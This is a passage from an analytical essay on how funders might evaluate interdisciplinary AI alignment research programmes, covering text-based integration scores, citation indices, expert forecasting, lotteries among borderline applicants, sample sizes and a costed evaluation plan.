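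Nelles and colleagues tried to measure integration itself with a tool called SIFT (Signals of Interdisciplinary Focus in Text). Two people picked 95 sentences from 19 proposals and marked each as weak, medium or strong evidence of interdisciplinary work. The software compares every sentence in a proposal with these examples. It keeps the closest 5 per cent of all sentences and uses them to calculate a score, adjusting for the proposal's length.

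Funded proposals generally outscored unfunded ones, and the pilot's applications outscored a random sample of 576 projects UKRI had previously funded. Scores then rose sharply in the final stage of the second round. Davé and colleagues attribute this largely to better guidance on what to demonstrate and a new section of the form for demonstrating it. The research itself may have changed much less, and an applicant could now use a language model to add suitable sentences in a minute.

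Two people rated 20 further proposals as a check. They agreed well with each other (a kappa of 0.75, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) but less well with SIFT, whose accuracy against their ratings was 0.6 and 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most disagreements involved proposals that SIFT rated high and people rated medium. The evaluators attribute this to proposals that contained all the right sentences but didn't convince an experienced reader.

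Experienced readers often disagree too. In the first round, UKRI's trained assessors scored short proposals for interdisciplinarity. The intraclass correlation, which is the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between proposals rather than disagreement between assessors, ranged from 0.06 to 0.35 across panels, with a median of 0.24. Even in the most consistent panel, about two-thirds of the variation came from disagreement between assessors.

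### What citations can and can't show

The disruption index is meant to separate papers that send a field in a new direction from papers that build on existing work. It uses three groups of later papers:

D = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

The disruption index D is (*a* − *b*)/(*a* + *b* + *c*), where *a* is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, *b* is the number that cite both, and *c* is the number that cite only the references. It runs from −1 to 1. If 20 later papers cite only the new paper, 30 cite both and 50 cite only its references, D is −0.1. Wu, Wang and Evans used this index to compare small and large teams.

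One criticism is that *c* can outweigh the other terms. If the paper cites one famous article that 10,000 others also cite, D falls almost to zero, however original the paper is. Missing data can instead inflate D. If a database has no record of the paper's references, all 50 papers that cite it count towards *a*, and D rises to 1. This could easily happen in alignment, where databases cover forum posts poorly.

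The index is also a poor measure of interdisciplinary work. Someone who builds on the finding about Borda's rule should cite the older voting theory as well, which adds to *b* and lowers the score. A paper that successfully brings in an idea from another field can therefore score lower than one that left out its sources.

Simple citation counts are hard to compare across fields because fields publish at different speeds. Machine-learning researchers post papers online and may cite one another within weeks, while an economics article can spend years in review. After two years, 40 citations in machine learning and eight in economics might represent equal success. Evaluators usually correct for this by dividing a paper's count by the average for its field and year, but a paper that combines the two fields has no obvious average to use.

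Much alignment work also appears outside journals. MATS alumni published most often on LessWrong, and Marblestone told the Federation of American Scientists that journals are probably too slow to be central to a focused research organization's work. Counting preprints and posts helps, but the count still measures attention. Hundreds of papers might cite an honesty test that no developer uses, or that developers use mainly to advertise their models.

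### Maps of the whole field

A funder might instead look at whether separate communities are starting to work together. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined 6,442 papers from 12 conferences. They used keywords to label papers as safety (such as robustness and control) or ethics (such as fairness and accountability), and found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one group.

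The links between the groups depended on a few people and papers. Five per cent of papers supplied more than 85 per cent of those links, and removing the 200 best-connected authors raised the within-group share to 89.7 per cent. This suggests a programme could make a visible difference by supporting a few dozen people who work in both communities.

The divide is probably less stark than the headline figure suggests. Roytburg and Miller class 51 per cent of authors with at least two papers as mixed, because their work matched keywords from both sides. The study also left out preprints, so it missed collaborations that never reached these conferences. Safety and ethics are also communities rather than disciplines, so two computer scientists could bridge them without bringing in any philosophy or economics. An economist who joined a safety team might not affect the figure.

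*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) examines what AI ethics and AI safety papers say about each other's field. It reports that 75 per cent of ethics papers never refer to AI safety, and only about 5 per cent of all the papers engage with the other field in any depth. Among papers that mention the other field, 5.5 per cent of ethics papers and 0.9 per cent of safety papers confront it directly. A citation count would record these attacks as links between the fields.

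These maps help a funder decide where to spend money, but they're poor tests of whether a programme worked. If the share of mixed collaborations rises by two percentage points in three years, the funder can't tell whether its 50 grants caused the rise.

### Measures closer to progress

Adoption by developers is the most direct evidence that someone can use a result. The funder could ask grantees for a contact at a company or testing institute, then ask that person what changed. It should sort the answers into categories such as "read it", "tested it" and "changed how we train or test a model". A careful test that led a developer to reject a method is also worth recording. But companies keep many decisions private, and a developer may adopt a method because it is cheap, so adoption is an imperfect measure of safety.

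Readers can use a deletion test to check whether another discipline has reused a project's work. They take a later paper that cites the project and ask whether the paper's main result would hold without the borrowed theorem, dataset or concept. If it would, the citation probably doesn't reflect real reuse. The same test on the original project shows whether each field contributed something the result needs, which none of the indices above can show.

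Blind comparison works for results that nobody has had time to use. The funder collects the best output from each funded team and each comparison team, removes names and acknowledgements, and asks experts from both fields which outputs make the most progress. The low agreement among UKRI's assessors shows why a few readers won't be enough. If one rating has reliability *r*, and readers' errors are independent, the average of *k* ratings has reliability

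k r / (1 + (k − 1) r)

With a correlation (*r*) of 0.24 between two readers' scores, the average of three readers' scores has a reliability of 0.49, and the average of eight has a reliability of 0.72. MATS mentors' ratings mostly reflected a single overall impression, so it may be better to ask readers about one thing at a time. Adding readers won't fix a bias they share, so comparisons are least trustworthy for the conceptual questions on which experts tend to make the same mistakes.

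### Forecasting the outcome in advance

Before awarding the money, a funder can also ask experts to predict specific results. For the library of flawed networks, they might estimate the chance that at least two outside groups will publish a finding based on it by 2030. This makes it harder for a programme to choose its definition of success afterwards.

The Federation of American Scientists tried this in 2023 with Metaculus, a forecasting website, in an exercise called FRO-casting. Wu (2024), in *Predicting Progress*, reports that 20 experts each reviewed one of five proposals for life-science FROs. Reviewers estimated the chance of reaching each of the proposal's two milestones, and its scientific and social impact if the project succeeded. Each extra point on the ten-point impact scale meant twice the impact, so an 8 was worth eight times as much as a 5. An unlikely project with a very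 large impact could therefore score higher than a safe one.

Wu and Dworkin (2023), in *Expected Utility Forecasting for Science Funding*, set out the calculation. When the second milestone builds on the first, the expected value is

u₁P₁ + (u₂ − u₁)P₂

where *u* is the value of having reached a milestone and *P* the chance of reaching it. Suppose a pilot library is worth 10 and has an 80 per cent chance of success, while the full library is worth 100 and has a 30 per cent chance. The expected value is 8 + 27, or 35. (For two unrelated outcomes, the answer should be u₁P₁ + u₂P₂. The paper's final formula subtracts an extra term by mistake, so a funder who copied it would undervalue those projects.)

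Wu and Dworkin's most useful idea is to forecast each milestone twice, with and without the funder's money. If experts give a project a 60 per cent chance with a grant and 35 per cent without one, the forecast effect of the grant is 25 percentage points. FRO-casting skipped the forecast without funding and assumed that nobody else would do the work. That assumption is generous to the grant, and alignment funders shouldn't copy it. Lean, for example, existed before the Lean FRO.

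After setting aside complaints about how the proposals were written, Wu found that two-thirds of the reviewers liked the approach or thought it worth pursuing. Some felt they were guessing, mainly because the two-page proposals gave little detail about methods. The pilot had no control group, so it doesn't show that forecasts help funders pick better projects. A later panel of experts was meant to settle the impact forecasts, but they may disagree as much as UKRI's did.

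Forecasts can also underestimate AI progress. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examines a tournament in which superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, gave language models chances of 9.3, 7.2 and 20.1 per cent of reaching the scores they later reached on three tests. Specialists did better, at 21.4, 25 and 43.5 per cent, but also underestimated the models. An alignment project might therefore beat its forecast only because AI tools sped up everyone's research. A funder can remove most of this problem by comparing the project with similar unfunded ones.

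### Finding a fair comparison

A lottery among borderline applicants is the best way to get such projects. The panel funds the clearly outstanding proposals, rejects the weak ones and draws lots among those it can't confidently rank. The evaluator then compares everyone who won the draw with everyone who lost, including winners who turned the money down and losers who found funding elsewhere. Losers with other grants belong in the comparison because the funder wants to know what its own money added.

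UKRI's first-round lottery created a small experiment of this kind, with 18 winners and nine losers. RAND Europe's *Understanding the optimal conditions and approaches for successful interdisciplinary research* describes a three-year study of the pilot, which would be a good opportunity to follow the losers as well. With groups this small, only a gap of about 40 percentage points could be distinguished from chance. Winning applications also tended to have higher SIFT scores than unfunded ones, which must be partly luck. In the second round, the budget covered every proposal in the top two bands and none below, so UKRI didn't hold a lottery. A funder who wants this evidence has to plan the lottery in advance.

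If a lottery is unacceptable, the near-miss comparison described in the first section is the next best choice. It works only if scores decide who gets funded. In the first round of its pilot, UKRI moved 44 short proposals up from a lower band, 33 to even out success rates between panels and 11 to balance applicants' characteristics and regions. Those reasons are understandable, but they meant that scores alone did not decide which proposals succeeded. The funder should keep the original scores and record every change.

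Randomly assigning people to rooms at a meeting, as was done at Harvard, shows only whether contact affects who works with whom. Allocating places at a sandpit by lottery would show whether it increases collaboration overall. If 60 suitable people apply for 30 places, an evaluator can later compare how often those who got places and those who didn't collaborate with other fields. The count should include collaborations with people who never attended, or an economist who replaced an outside engineer with one from the sandpit would count as a gain. Participants also influence one another, so ten sandpits of 30 people would provide much better evidence than one meeting of 300.

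None of these designs works for a single FRO, because there is nothing similar to compare it with. The funder's best option is probably to forecast outcomes with and without the funding and to agree on decision points in advance.

### How many projects does it take?

Suppose 30 per cent of unfunded teams would still be collaborating across fields after four years, and a funder hopes to raise this to 50 per cent. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm if there is no effect, the number needed in each group is

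n = [1.96 √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is 0.3, p₂ is 0.5 and *m* is their average, 0.4. The top of the fraction is about 3.72 and the bottom is 0.04, so each group needs about 93 teams. Smaller effects need far more:

| Rise in lasting collaboration | Teams needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 30% to 60% | 42 |
| 30% to 50% | 93 |
| 30% to 40% | 356 |

The AI Security Institute had 101 finalists in the first round of the Alignment Project and funded 60. Even choosing the winners by lottery from all 101 would have supplied too few teams for a reliable test. A more realistic design would have funded the best 40, rejected the weakest 21 and chosen 20 of the other 40 by lottery. Comparing the lottery's 20 winners with its 20 losers after one round would reliably detect only a rise in the success rate from 30 to about 73 per cent or more, which is far larger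 than a grant is likely to produce.

Five such rounds would be enough, but one funder may not be able to run that many. Several funders could pool their results if they agreed to measure the same outcome at the same follow-up date. The evaluator should compare winners with losers within each round and then average the differences, because one round may attract stronger applicants or fund a larger share of them.

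### A plan for one programme

A programme might receive about 100 full proposals a year from mixed teams and award 50 three-year grants of £250,000. The panel would fund the 20 best, reject the 20 weakest and choose 30 of the remaining 60 by lottery. Four yearly rounds would cost £50 million and produce 120 lottery winners and 120 losers to compare. If evaluators lost touch with a fifth of each group, 96 teams would remain in each.

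The main outcome would be lasting collaboration, meaning that after four years people from at least two fields are still producing joint work that passes the deletion test. The grants will have ended a year earlier, so the teams won't be together just because someone is paying them.

| When | What to record | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Before the draw | Original scores, past joint work, each member's field, and five experts' forecasts with and without funding | £60,000 |
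| After one year | Who is doing the project, who pays for it, and what each field has contributed | £48,000 |
| After four years | Lasting collaboration, adoption, reuse, careers, and blind ratings by eight readers | £240,000 |
| Throughout | A half-time evaluator for eight years | £320,000 |

The total is £668,000, or 1.3 per cent of the grant money, based on £50 for each expert's forecasts on a project, £100 for each blind reading, and £200 to a team for each survey it answers. Paying the unfunded teams is important because they have little other reason to reply.

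The list includes careers because the National Academies recommend evaluating a team's effect on its members as well as its working relationships and outputs. A programme that produces good papers but leaves its economists unable to find jobs will struggle to recruit more economists.

The funder should publish the definitions and stopping rules before the first draw. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) similarly registered a plan for a survey of research practices. The survey's pilot also shows the limits of a small sample. It looked at ten papers, and a practice missing from all ten could still occur in up to 27.8 per cent of the literature.

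The first decision would come after two rounds, when 60 losing teams had reached the one-year check. If 40 or more of them were doing much the same project with money from elsewhere, the funder should stop, because its grants would mostly be replacing other funders' money. Stopping would leave £25 million for something else.

The funder would use the four-year results to decide whether to renew the programme. If grants raised lasting collaboration by 20 percentage points, each additional collaboration would have cost £1.25 million. At 10 points the cost would be £2.5 million, and at 5 points £5 million. A funder willing to pay up to £2.5 million for each one should stop if its best estimate is below 10 points. The margin of error would be about 14 points either way, so an estimate near 10 points would leave real doubt about which side of it the true effect was on. Requiring statistical significance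 wouldn't remove that doubt, and the funder has to spend the money on something either way.

The funder should also stop if the teams stay together but blind readers rate their work no higher than the losing applicants' and nobody outside the teams has used it. Those teams would have become good at collaborating without producing much that is useful for alignment.

### Can alignment wait for the results?

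Some alignment researchers expect AI far more capable than people within a few years. If the funder waits four years to measure each round's results, it will have paid for all four rounds before seeing the first results, and it won't have the last until the eighth year. If the decisive period comes sooner, the funder will find out which formats worked too late to use that knowledge.

The plan doesn't delay any grants, though this would be a good argument against one that did. A lottery among borderline projects takes an afternoon, and the same amount of money goes out on the same day as it would without one. The main loss is that some borderline projects lose funding to others that may be slightly worse, but the panel couldn't confidently tell them apart. The forecasts are ready before the first grant, and the one-year check comes early enough to redirect half the budget.

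A funder could get some evidence even sooner by emailing the Alignment Project's 41 rejected finalists and the applicants on MATS's waiting list. This would take a few months and provide the comparisons suggested in earlier sections, though both groups are too small to support many firm conclusions.

A funder who is nearly certain that only the next two years matter should keep the forecasts and the one-year check and drop the rest of the plan. Most funders are less certain. If a funder has a 50 per cent chance of later having another £50 million to spend on similar work, its expected later spending is £25 million. The full plan then pays for itself if the results make that money about 2.7 per cent more useful.
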